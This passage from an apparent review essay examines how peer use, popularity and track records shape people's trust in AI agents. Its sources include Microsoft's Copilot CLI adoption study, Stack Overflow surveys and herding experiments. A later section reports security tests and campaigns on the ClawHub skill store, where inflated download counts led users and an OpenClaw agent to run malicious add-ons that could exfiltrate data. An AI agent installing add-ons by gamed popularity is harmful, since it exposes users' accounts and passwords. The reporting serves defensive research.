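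Performance information can also help people decide when to use a tool. Participants in the three experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* were told an algorithm's accuracy and given feedback and training that let them assess their own skill. They then ignored the algorithm when the task was easier and relied on it when the task was harder, which is close to calibrated trust. A developer who knows only that most of the team uses an agent has no comparable way to decide which tasks to give it.

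But people don't always respond sensibly to performance. In five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants saw forecasts by an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then decided whether to tie their earnings to the algorithm's future forecasts. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after both made the same mistake.

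Direct experience had too much influence here. If the same happens with agents, a developer who sees one bad mistake on the first morning may give up a tool that works well overall. Colleagues with a year's experience would be a better guide, if they had noticed the agent's failures as well as its successes. Trust can therefore be badly calibrated even when performance influences it more than peers do, and listening to peers can sometimes improve the calibration.

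### Combining one's own experience with other people's

People can usually draw on both their own experience and other people's, so a useful theory should describe how they combine the two. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) presents one such theory, the Trust Inference and Propagation model, for teams of people and robots. The model extends an earlier one of direct experience from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020).

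The model gives each person two running totals for each robot: α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Expected trust is

trust = α / (α + β),

which is always between 0 and 1. A person's actual ratings scatter around this value according to a beta distribution, a standard probability distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

After working with the robot, the person updates both totals:

new α = old α + s × share of successes

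new β = old β + f × share of failures

Here s and f describe how strongly this person responds to success and failure. Someone who reacts to failures as sharply as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did would have a large f.

A teammate's opinion works through the difference between the two people's trust in the robot. If the teammate trusts it more, the person gains good experience:

new α = old α + ŝ × trust in the teammate × (teammate's trust − own trust)

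If the teammate trusts the robot less than the person does, β rises in the same way, with its own coefficient f̂. The teammate's report has little effect if the person doesn't trust the teammate, and no effect if it matches the person's own opinion.

Suppose a newcomer begins with α = 3 and β = 2, and so trusts an AI agent at 0.6. Let all four coefficients be 2. The agent then completes five tasks out of ten, so both totals rise by 1 and trust falls to 4/7, or 0.57. Next, a colleague whom the newcomer trusts at 0.8 reports trusting the agent at 0.9. α rises by 2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.57) ≈ 0.53, which returns trust to 0.60 and offsets the drop from the session in which half the tasks failed.

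| What happens | α | β | Newcomer's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| The agent completes 5 tasks out of 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| One colleague reports a trust of 0.9 | 4.53 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Five more colleagues report the same | 6.59 | 3 | 0.69 |

These coefficients are invented, and someone who gave less weight to reports would change less. But the last row illustrates a general feature of the model. The newcomer counts all six reports as new experience, even if five of the colleagues copied the first. The formula discounts each report according to trust in the teammate, but it doesn't account for where the teammate's opinion came from. A person who followed it would make the mistake that Grebe and colleagues observed in the laboratory, where confidence kept rising as copied guesses accumulated.

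Direct experience has more influence over time. If the agent keeps completing half its tasks and one colleague reports 0.9 after every session, the newcomer's trust settles at about 0.60, instead of the 0.50 it would reach without the colleague. The reports move trust about a quarter of the way from the newcomer's own evidence to the colleague's opinion, and it stays there as long as they continue. The effect of a single report fades over later sessions.

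That fading only partly fits the route-planner results. The model counts successes and failures, but the students had none to count, so the model can't explain why endorsements lost their influence after consistent routes but not after random ones.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, who looked for threats in simulated scenes with the help of two drones. One drone was right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone at ten locations and then saw how many correct choices they and the drone had made. They rated their trust in that drone and passed the rating to their teammate, who had just worked with the other drone and used the rating to update their own trust in the first.

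The full model fitted people's ratings better than a version without second-hand experience. Its typical error on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for the simpler version. But the full model had a built-in advantage, because it has two extra coefficients for each person and drone, and Guo and colleagues measured the errors on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The simpler version also can't change a person's trust in a drone after a session with the other one.

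The experiment is still good evidence that people learn from teammates' reports, but it doesn't show that they learn more from reports than from their own experience. The reports were also unusually reliable. Each came from someone who had just seen the drone's score, and the two teammates shared a bonus, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. A developer who notices that a colleague no longer gets permission prompts has much less evidence of the agent's reliability.

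### Experiments with language models

The earlier studies, with mazes, route planners and drones, used simpler systems that gave narrow help and mostly couldn't explain their output. Two recent experiments used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and AI agents. One varied social information, and the other varied the model's track record.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 4,927 American adults rated answers that Google's AI had written to nine search questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccines. One group of 857 saw a line after each answer giving the percentage of users who had found AI-generated information on the topic helpful. The experimenters picked this number at random, from 65% to 95% for some answers and from 5% to 35% for others. The low percentages reduced trust by about 0.21 points on a seven-point scale.

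Another group saw answers with links to references, and in some versions the experimenters had replaced one link with a broken, invalid or invented one. This lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results seem to show that an arbitrary popularity figure affects trust ten times as much as a real defect.

That comparison puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because readers would usually have to follow a link to discover that it was bad. The contrast was also incomplete, because Li and Aral did not change two of the nine answers, for which Google's original references already included invented ones.

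Easily visible signs of unreliability affected trust more than popularity did. A third group saw coloured highlighting, with green for statements that had support online and orange for those that conflicted with other sources or lacked support. Showing only the orange highlights, instead of both colours, lowered trust by 0.338 points, more than the low popularity figures did. People may focus on whichever evidence they can see, whether about other users or the answer itself.

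Li and Aral asked about the topic instead of the answer because each AI-generated answer is new, so no earlier user can have rated it. A colleague's recommendation of an AI agent has the same problem, because it is based on tasks other than the one the agent will do next.

The second experiment tested whether people learn from a language model's mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser, which in most versions was a language model. The experimenters instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Participants heard nothing about what other users thought.

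People learned which models to rely on if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so a good record gave the helpful model no advantage.

The first experiment tracked this learning in 123 students, who all received feedback. When the model disagreed with them, the share who adopted its answer rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth if it was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. On the next question, which the students had been unsure about, the model that had given four wrong answers in a row still persuaded 61% of them, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. The model was GPT-4.5,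 which OpenAI has since retired.

Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall when people saw errors, rather than building gradually. Some users may therefore be willing to delegate to an agent before they know its record or its popularity. For them, seeing a colleague use the agent may mainly remove a remaining doubt.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether other people's use of an AI agent affects trust more than the agent's own record of accuracy does. Li and Aral's participants rated single answers without learning how accurate earlier ones had been, and Jones and colleagues' participants had no information about other users. Neither experiment involved a tool that could change files or send messages, so neither measured how closely people would supervise one.

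A test of agents would have to measure more than whether people use them. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, argues that use or delegation alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how trustworthy the system is. If news of colleagues' adoption persuades a developer to use a reliable agent, the developer's trust may be better calibrated than before. But if the developer also stops reading the agent's changes, whether that trust is calibrated depends on how often the changes are wrong, which is hard to learn when errors go unnoticed. This developer resembles the participants who never saw the correct answers, except that the developer can also see what everyone else is doing.

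## Who takes up AI agents at work, and what keeps them using them?

The best field evidence on who takes up an AI agent comes from Microsoft, where use of command-line coding agents took off in January 2026. Microsoft's engineers were choosing a real agent for their own work, unlike participants in the maze and route-planner experiments, who chose simple helpers for artificial tasks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, combined the company's usage logs with its personnel records to see which engineers tried the agent and which of each engineer's coworkers were already using it.

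Researchers outside a company can rarely see everything about how its employees use AI agents. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted a coding agent by February 2026. They looked for traces such as an agent's name on a change to the code. But developers can switch these traces off, so a project without any may still have used an agent.

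### How the Microsoft study worked

The adoption part of the study covers Copilot CLI, a coding agent made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Engineers run it from a terminal, a window for typing commands. Murphy-Hill and colleagues included every Microsoft employee with a software engineer's job title, except those who had ever held a Claude Code licence and those in two large divisions with broad access to it. They excluded these engineers because deciding whether to use a second agent is different from deciding whether to use a first. They also excluded anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January 5, and followed everyone else until April 29.

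Engineers counted as first-time users after opening Copilot CLI a single time, and as retained if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with that first use, or roughly half the working days. An engineer who gave up the tool in the third week could therefore still count as retained.

For each engineer, the researchers worked out who nearby had used the tool in the previous 14 days. They looked at engineers under the same senior manager (the manager's manager), at review partners, with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three code reviews in the three months before the rollout, and at the engineer's direct manager. The statistical model for first use was a logistic regression:

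log odds of first use this week = week + division + engineer's characteristics + colleagues' recent use

The week term accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday. The division term accounts for lasting differences between broad divisions, such as leaders in one encouraging the tool more. The characteristics were career stage, years at Microsoft, pull requests per week before the rollout, and days spent using the older version of Copilot built into code editors. Each engineer had one row of data per week up to their first use of the tool. The retention model had the same terms but only one row for each person who tried the tool, and colleagues' use was measured in the week that person first used it.

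The results are changes in odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A rise of 216% multiplies the odds by 3.16, but it doesn't always make the event 3.16 times as likely. It would roughly triple an engineer's chance of trying the tool in a given week if that chance started at 2%, taking it to about 6%, but would raise a 50% chance only to 76%.

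| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of peers under the same senior manager used the tool | None did | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used the tool | Manager did not | +82% | +22% |
| Over a quarter of review partners used the tool | None did | +54% | Similar rise |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days | Never used it | +83% | About −12% to −15% |
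| Created two or more pull requests a week | Created none | +34% | +31% |
| In first year at Microsoft | 5–15 years there | +11% | No clear difference |

Career stage made a modest difference to who tried the tool but had little to do with who kept using it. Compared with mid-level engineers, junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying it, and engineers one step above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also surveyed people who had attended an internal event about these agents, and received 609 responses. One developer thought the agents suited experienced engineers, who can divide work into small pieces and check the results.

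### Do peers start it and experience sustain it?

In the table, colleagues' use was more strongly associated with first use than with retention, while the figures for coding activity were nearly the same for both. This might mean that peers get people to start using an agent and experience keeps them using it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues lean towards this reading when they call adoption "substantially social" and retention "substantially behavioral".

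Colleagues' use was also the strongest predictor of retention. People whose peers under the same senior manager used the agents heavily had 66% higher odds of continuing to use them, about twice the increase for the busiest coders. The study's abstract describes retention as associated more with coding activity than with demographics, a comparison that does not include peers' use.

Coding activity is also a poor measure of experience with the agent, since the researchers counted pull requests from before anyone in the sample had tried it. Busy engineers may keep using the agent because they have more work to give it. Engineers who had already used Copilot in a code editor, the closest thing to relevant experience in the data, were less likely to keep using the agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on.

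The drop from 216% to 66% also exaggerates the difference between starting and staying, because the 216% applies to a small chance that recurs every week, while the 66% applies to a single outcome. Suppose that engineers whose colleagues don't use the tool have a 2% chance of trying it each week, and that 40% of those who try it stay. For engineers whose colleagues use it heavily, the weekly chance would be 6% and the share who stay 53%. If those weekly chances held for 16 weeks, 63% of engineers with heavy use among their colleagues would have tried the tool, compared with 28% of those with none. Colleagues' use would still make more difference to starting (35 percentage points) than to staying (13 points).

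The retention figure may understate how much colleagues help a person keep using an agent. Engineers surrounded by users were more likely to continue, even though they were probably less keen on average to begin with. Someone who tries an agent with no users nearby is probably keen already, while people who try it because everyone else has are likely to be less keen and so more prone to drop out.

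Retention also doesn't measure reliability. The researchers didn't record how often Copilot CLI made mistakes, whether engineers noticed them, or how closely anyone supervised it. Engineers may keep using an unreliable agent because it is fast, or drop a reliable one because it doesn't suit their work. Their employer can also choose the agent for them. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used only data from before the announcement, because engineers who switched as a result of it would have seemed to adopt Copilot CLI by choice.

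### Peer influence or similarity?

Engineers under the same senior manager may take up a tool at about the same time without influencing each other. They may have been alike to begin with (homophily), or something may have affected them all, such as a training session or an instruction from management. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate peer influence from homophily.

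Similarity among colleagues could alone produce figures this large. Suppose engineers don't influence each other, but those in one group work mostly in the terminal and each have a 6% chance of trying the tool in any week, while those in another group prefer graphical editors and each have a 2% chance. After a few weeks, the first group will contain many more users, and engineers with many users around them will appear to have about three times the odds of trying the tool. The division term in the Microsoft model would remove this pattern if the groups were in different divisions, but not if they were two teams in the same division.

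The association was much stronger for the wider group under a senior manager than for review partners. If engineers mainly learned by watching each other work, it should be strongest for review partners, because they read each other's code. Members of the wider group are likely to share priorities, training and perhaps instructions, so the result suggests a common cause at least as much as peer influence. However, the share of review partners using the tool is probably a noisier measure, since an engineer with three review partners goes from 0% to 33% as soon as one of them opens the tool. This noise tends to weaken an association, so close colleagues may matter more than the 54% figure implies.

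Murphy-Hill and colleagues advise companies to make engineers' use of agents visible to each other. This would spread the tool if peer influence explains the figures, but it might change little if the cause is similarity among engineers or instructions from managers. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages their use, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their interpretation.

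A better test would assign a tool at random, so that chance decided how many of a person's colleagues had it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) came close, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings that is much less autonomous than a coding agent. These workers used it in 41% of weeks on average.

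The share of colleagues with a licence barely predicted how often people used the assistant. For the median worker, 11.9% of the team had a licence. Compared with having no licensed colleagues, this was associated with an increase of at most 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks with any use. With a quarter of the team licensed, the same estimate implies an increase of about 1.4 points, much smaller than the associations in the later Microsoft study.

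This is only weak evidence against peer influence. Firms could choose who received some of their licences, and Dillon et al. say they can't estimate the causal effect of coworkers' access. The median worker had only one close coworker with a licence, who may not have used it much. People may also not notice when a coworker uses AI to summarise an inbox. About 90% of those with a licence tried the assistant at least once, so the result is more about how often people used it than whether they started.

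Which firm people worked for mattered far more, explaining about a quarter of the variation in use. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Dillon and colleagues suspect that differences in training or management explain the gap.

A survey of the wider American workforce also suggests that management matters. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, analysed Gallup survey answers from more than 30,000 employees between 2023 and early 2026. Employees who said that their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after adjusting for demographics. This was the strongest correlate of frequent use in the study, though frequent users may also be more likely to know their employer's plans for AI. Since 2024, frequent use has grown mainly because occasional users began using AI more often,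 not because new people started. Peers may therefore have fewer colleagues left to persuade to start, and more whose habits they could still influence.

Social influence can also reduce use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which workers relied on AI less when a human resources evaluator could see that they were using it. Because visibility was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by similar people behaving alike. But the experiment didn't test whether seeing others use AI affects a worker's own use.

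### Was following colleagues a good choice?

Engineers who followed their colleagues may have chosen well. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that people who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code in the first week of the rollout merged 24% more pull requests afterward than they otherwise would have, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. They used the output of engineers who never tried either agent to estimate how many pull requests the early users would have merged without the agents. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no increase.

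The gain also lasted. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, in which the gain had disappeared by the third month.

But the 24% figure covers only people who were already using an agent in the first week, so it doesn't directly describe followers. A second analysis includes those who started later and compares each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Some of this difference may arise because people use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier.

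The number of merged pull requests also measures quantity, so it would go up if engineers merged more changes with an agent's help, even if the agent introduced more faults. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call quality the pressing open question. Their results are good evidence that these agents help engineers produce more, but they don't show how far anyone should trust an agent to work unsupervised.

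### Rising use and falling trust

In 2025, developers' use of AI tools rose while their trust in them fell. In Stack Overflow's annual surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). The share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, The Decoder reports. Over the same year, active distrust rose from 31% to 46%, and the share with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70% to 60% (Tech Brew, 2025).

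Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's own channels. A change between years may partly reflect who answered, so these figures don't show that individual developers lost trust as they used AI more.

Within a single survey, people who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had a positive view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller survey, described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. Using AI may make people trust it more, or people who trust it may use it more.

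Trust may have stopped falling in 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of about 1,100 people. In that survey, 59% used AI agents at work, up from 31% in the 2025 annual survey. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%, and the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%. The April sample was far smaller than the annual one, so some of these changes may come from a different mix of respondents.

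Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) goes further and describes a huge increase in trust, with 87% of respondents having at least some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. The 87% combines several quite different answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
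| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks counts towards the 87%, but might well have answered "distrust" the year before. Another 12.3% said they didn't trust AI for most work tasks.

The most common answer helps explain why use can rise without much trust. Developers who doubt an agent's accuracy can still save time with it if its mistakes are easy to catch, whether or not their colleagues use it. The tasks they choose fit this explanation. In the 2026 survey, 67% of those who developed with AI used it to write code in areas they already knew, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems that customers depend on.

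## How well does an agent's popularity reflect its reliability?

A developer with no colleagues to watch can still see how popular an agent is with strangers. Add-on stores and code-sharing sites show downloads, ratings and stars (a kind of public bookmark), and forums show upvotes. These figures cover far more people than a small team, but they are a good guide to reliability only if people download or upvote an agent because it works. Two large experiments, neither about AI, show how far popularity can differ from quality when people see each other's choices.

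### Songs and comments

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same market for songs many times to see whether the same songs would become popular each time. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* describes how 14,341 participants, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, chose from 48 songs by unknown bands, rated the ones they listened to, and could then download them for free.

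A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", and each person saw only the counts from their own world. Every count started at zero, so the same songs gained popularity independently in each world. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts, where participants could not copy one another.

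In all eight worlds with download counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group without counts. Success was also harder to predict. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in each pair of worlds. The shares differed more than they did between random halves of the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

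The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The songs appeared in random order the first time, but the second time the most downloaded songs came first. The songs' success was more unequal and less predictable in the second run. The two runs drew somewhat different people (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

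The counts seem to have had more effect on which songs people tried than on what they thought of them. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and concluded that social influence affected whether people listened to a song, but not whether they then downloaded it. This is reassuring for songs, because listening to a bad one wastes only a few minutes. Trying an AI agent can be riskier, since it may delete a file or leak a password the first time it runs.

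In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether a single vote on a comment can change later ones. Over five months, they randomly divided 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site into three groups. They upvoted each comment in one group as soon as it appeared, downvoted each comment in another, and left the third group alone. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the votes had to be random because a comment with a high early score might otherwise get more upvotes simply for being good.

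A fake upvote from the researchers made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average, MIT News reports. Fake downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but other readers gave enough upvotes to cancel them out. Taylor writes that the fake votes didn't seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

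If add-on stores work the same way, false praise will last longer than unfair criticism. But the effect varied by topic, appearing for politics, business, and culture and society but not for IT, economics, fun or general news. Ratings may also be harder to distort when people can learn about quality elsewhere. *Culling the herd* (2016), which reports randomised experiments with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, found less herding than earlier studies and suggests this as the reason.

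### Reddit discussions of agents

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied discussions of AI agents on Reddit. They collected 417 threads from r/openclaw and 448 from r/moltbook between January 1 and February 6, 2026. People in r/openclaw discuss how to set up and repair OpenClaw, an agent that was then spreading fast. r/moltbook is more speculative and takes its name from Moltbook, a social network that OpenClaw agents can join.

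Shi and DiFranzo recorded when a comment in each thread first asked for or offered evidence. They compared the highest-scoring quarter of threads, which they called highly visible, with the rest. Among r/moltbook threads where such a comment appeared, it came within an hour in 27% of the highly visible threads and 72% of the others. The median delay was 4.2 hours in highly visible threads and 20 minutes in the others. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers of a popular thread may assume someone else has already checked it.

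These percentages leave out the threads where nobody mentioned evidence, which were much more common among the less visible ones. Including them changes the picture:

| Time since the post | Highly visible r/moltbook threads with evidence (of 112) | Other r/moltbook threads with evidence (of 336) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| End of the study | 33% | 16% |

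The difference at one hour is small enough to be chance, and by six hours the popular threads are ahead. A likely reason is that most threads were short. The r/moltbook threads averaged about two comments each, so any evidence in a quiet thread had to come early. Popular threads stay active longer and can attract evidence the next day, which raises their median delay.

The scores also date from the end of the study. Someone reading a thread in its first hour couldn't have seen the score it would eventually reach, so that score can't have discouraged them from asking for evidence. A thread also needed a score of only 6 in r/moltbook, or 3 in r/openclaw, to count as highly visible.

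Shi and DiFranzo searched for evidence using web addresses and keywords such as "source", "link" and "verify". They acknowledge that this would miss a sarcastic reply or a technical objection. It could also mistake the phrase "open source" for a request for evidence. In r/openclaw, the median delay before evidence appeared was 0.00 hours, or less than 18 seconds, for both highly visible threads and the others. Few people can read a post and reply with evidence that quickly, so some of these matches were probably automatic comments containing links. The two groups differed only among the slower threads. Among threads with evidence, the slowest quarter of the highly visible ones took about four hours or more to get it, compared with about five minutes or more for the slowest quarter of the others.

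Shi and DiFranzo found that a popular claim about agents can circulate for hours before anyone asks for evidence. Their data don't show that popularity caused the delays, and they don't claim it did. They also didn't check whether popular posts were less accurate.

### OpenClaw and its add-on store

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, then renamed it Moltbot and later OpenClaw. By February 15 it had 196,000 stars on GitHub, according to Willison (2026).

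The agent's GitHub stars were poor evidence of its reliability. When it had 83,000 stars, The Stack quoted Steinberger as saying "It's not finished, I know about the sharp edges" and advising most non-technical people not to install it. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project without running it, and some people probably did because the idea excited them.

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions for particular tasks. They find skills in a public store called ClawHub, which shows how many times people have downloaded each one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days between March and June 2026. A skill can use whatever files, accounts and passwords the agent has access to, so a bad one can do serious harm.

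Security researchers have twice shown that people will run an add-on whose popularity is fake. Around the end of January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, published an add-on called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people think like Elon Musk. O'Reilly told The Stack that he had inflated its download count to over 4,000. It went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the add-on did nothing worse than show users a message saying they had been harmlessly hacked.

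The security company Silverfort ran a similar test with an add-on for managing Outlook email and calendars. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that after the company inflated the download count, the add-on ranked first in its category. Users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each time, it sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. A real attacker could have taken passwords. Silverfort reported the weakness on March 16 to ClawHub, which fixed it within a day.

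Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find an add-on for email and calendar tasks. The agent picked Silverfort's own, explaining that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. Unlike the language models in Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, this agent had little private information, and the score already included the crowd's apparent choices. If agents routinely choose their own add-ons this way, fake downloads could lead to real ones without any person looking at the count.

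Neither test shows how much the inflated count mattered, because neither researcher published the same add-on with a low count for comparison. Some people might have installed "What Would Elon Do" for its name, or the Outlook add-on because they needed one. A higher count also moved the add-on up the list, so people may have chosen it because they saw it first. The 3,900 runs could have come from far fewer users. If each user's agent ran the add-on ten times a day, 65 users would account for all of them. Silverfort also has a commercial interest in describing the danger as serious, since it sells security products and recommends its own plug-in as a remedy.

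*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with songs that provides the controlled test missing here. In an online market with 12,207 participants, the researchers reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs looked popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Fake counts can therefore create real demand, at least for music, though the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for software that can read a person's email.

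*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign on ClawHub in which attackers gave malicious add-ons names like those of popular ones and inflated their downloads and ratings. By February 5, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts. The password manager company 1Password reported that a Twitter add-on designed to deliver malware was at one point the most downloaded on ClawHub, though it is unclear how many of its downloads were real.

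ClawHub responded with automated screening, but Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious add-ons available between February and May. One was a finance adviser whose publisher could earn commission from the products it recommended. A user who thought its advice was good might well have recommended the add-on to others.

### Are popular add-ons safer?

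*SkillProbe* (2026) reports an automated audit of the 2,500 most downloaded add-ons on ClawHub, in which download counts were a weak indicator of security. Overall, 30.4% of the add-ons broke security rules seriously enough to get only conditional approval, and that share stayed between about 20% and 35% from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

But all 2,500 add-ons were popular by the standards of a store with tens of thousands of listings, so the audit can't show whether they were safer than the thousands that hardly anyone had downloaded.

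*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) offers some evidence that popularity can be a sign of safety. Its scans found almost no critical problems in the 100 most popular add-ons on another store, skills.sh, but found them in up to 10.9% of add-ons across all of ClawHub. The report suggests that popularity may have filtered out bad add-ons on skills.sh, but its scans didn't cover the less popular ones there, so the difference might come from the stores instead. Up to 9% of those top 100 also had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as careless handling of passwords.

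Automated scans are an unreliable standard. Xiong and Zhang compared three scanners whose results ClawHub displays and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 add-ons all three had assessed. Two people with software security experience also examined 180 add-ons sampled from a group of 276. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the add-ons that these two judged to need review, when the results were weighted to represent the whole group. So a popular add-on with a clean scan could still be dangerous.

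People had left very little feedback to make up for this. Of the add-ons listed in June, 78% had no stars or comments, and 85% of those with readable text showed signs of using sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or handling passwords. Downloads were much more common than feedback, but the top tenth of add-ons received 47% of them. Download counts also did not reliably predict which add-ons would still be listed about three weeks later.

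All these studies concern security, which is only part of reliability. An add-on with no security flaws can still book the wrong flight or misread a spreadsheet. None of the studies measured how often popular and unpopular add-ons complete their tasks, so we don't know how well downloads predict ordinary failures.

### When popularity carries information

Popularity is most informative when many people have judged a product for themselves. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* points out that popularity rankings are useful only if good options become popular early. In Music Lab, participants who saw no download counts had to choose for themselves, but when counts were visible, later downloads partly repeated earlier ones, as in the cascade model.

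A crowd can also recover from a bad start if enough of its members resist the popular choice, as people with contrary signals did in the longest urn experiments. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how each such choice makes the better option more popular, which encourages others to choose it until it takes the lead. But people must be able to tell which option is better, and that is harder with AI agents than with songs because agents' failures can go unnoticed.

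Popularity is better evidence of an agent's reliability when its failures are easy to see. If an agent often writes code that won't run, users will find out quickly, and many will stop using it. A large number of long-standing users is then decent evidence that the agent doesn't have this fault. It is much weaker evidence that the agent doesn't send private data to a stranger, because users who don't notice have no reason to leave. In either case, download counts are worse evidence than continued use, since they include everyone who gave up after the first day.

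Popularity also has to be hard to fake, because a high download count can become a warning sign once attackers learn to inflate it. In an invented example, a store has 1,000 add-ons, of which 100 are malicious, and 180 of the 900 harmless ones have high download counts. If only 5 malicious add-ons also have high counts, then 5 of the 185 popular add-ons are malicious, or 2.7%. If attackers can easily raise that number to 50, the share rises to 50 of 230, or 22%. A user who picks a popular add-on is then about twice as likely to get a malicious one as a user who picks at random.

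Even an uninflated popularity count doesn't show how closely people supervise the agent. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey found that many developers trust AI when its output is easy to verify, so an agent that makes frequent mistakes could still become popular. A newcomer who stopped checking its output because it was popular would be relying on a reputation that other people's checking had helped to create.

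## Are people checking agents less, and are their peers the cause?

Evidence on how much users still check their agents is incomplete. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which can see how Claude Code users answer permission prompts. These users approve nearly everything, and many have arranged to see fewer prompts. It is much harder to say whether colleagues are the reason, because hardly anyone has recorded how a developer's teammates supervise their agents.

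### What people do with permission prompts

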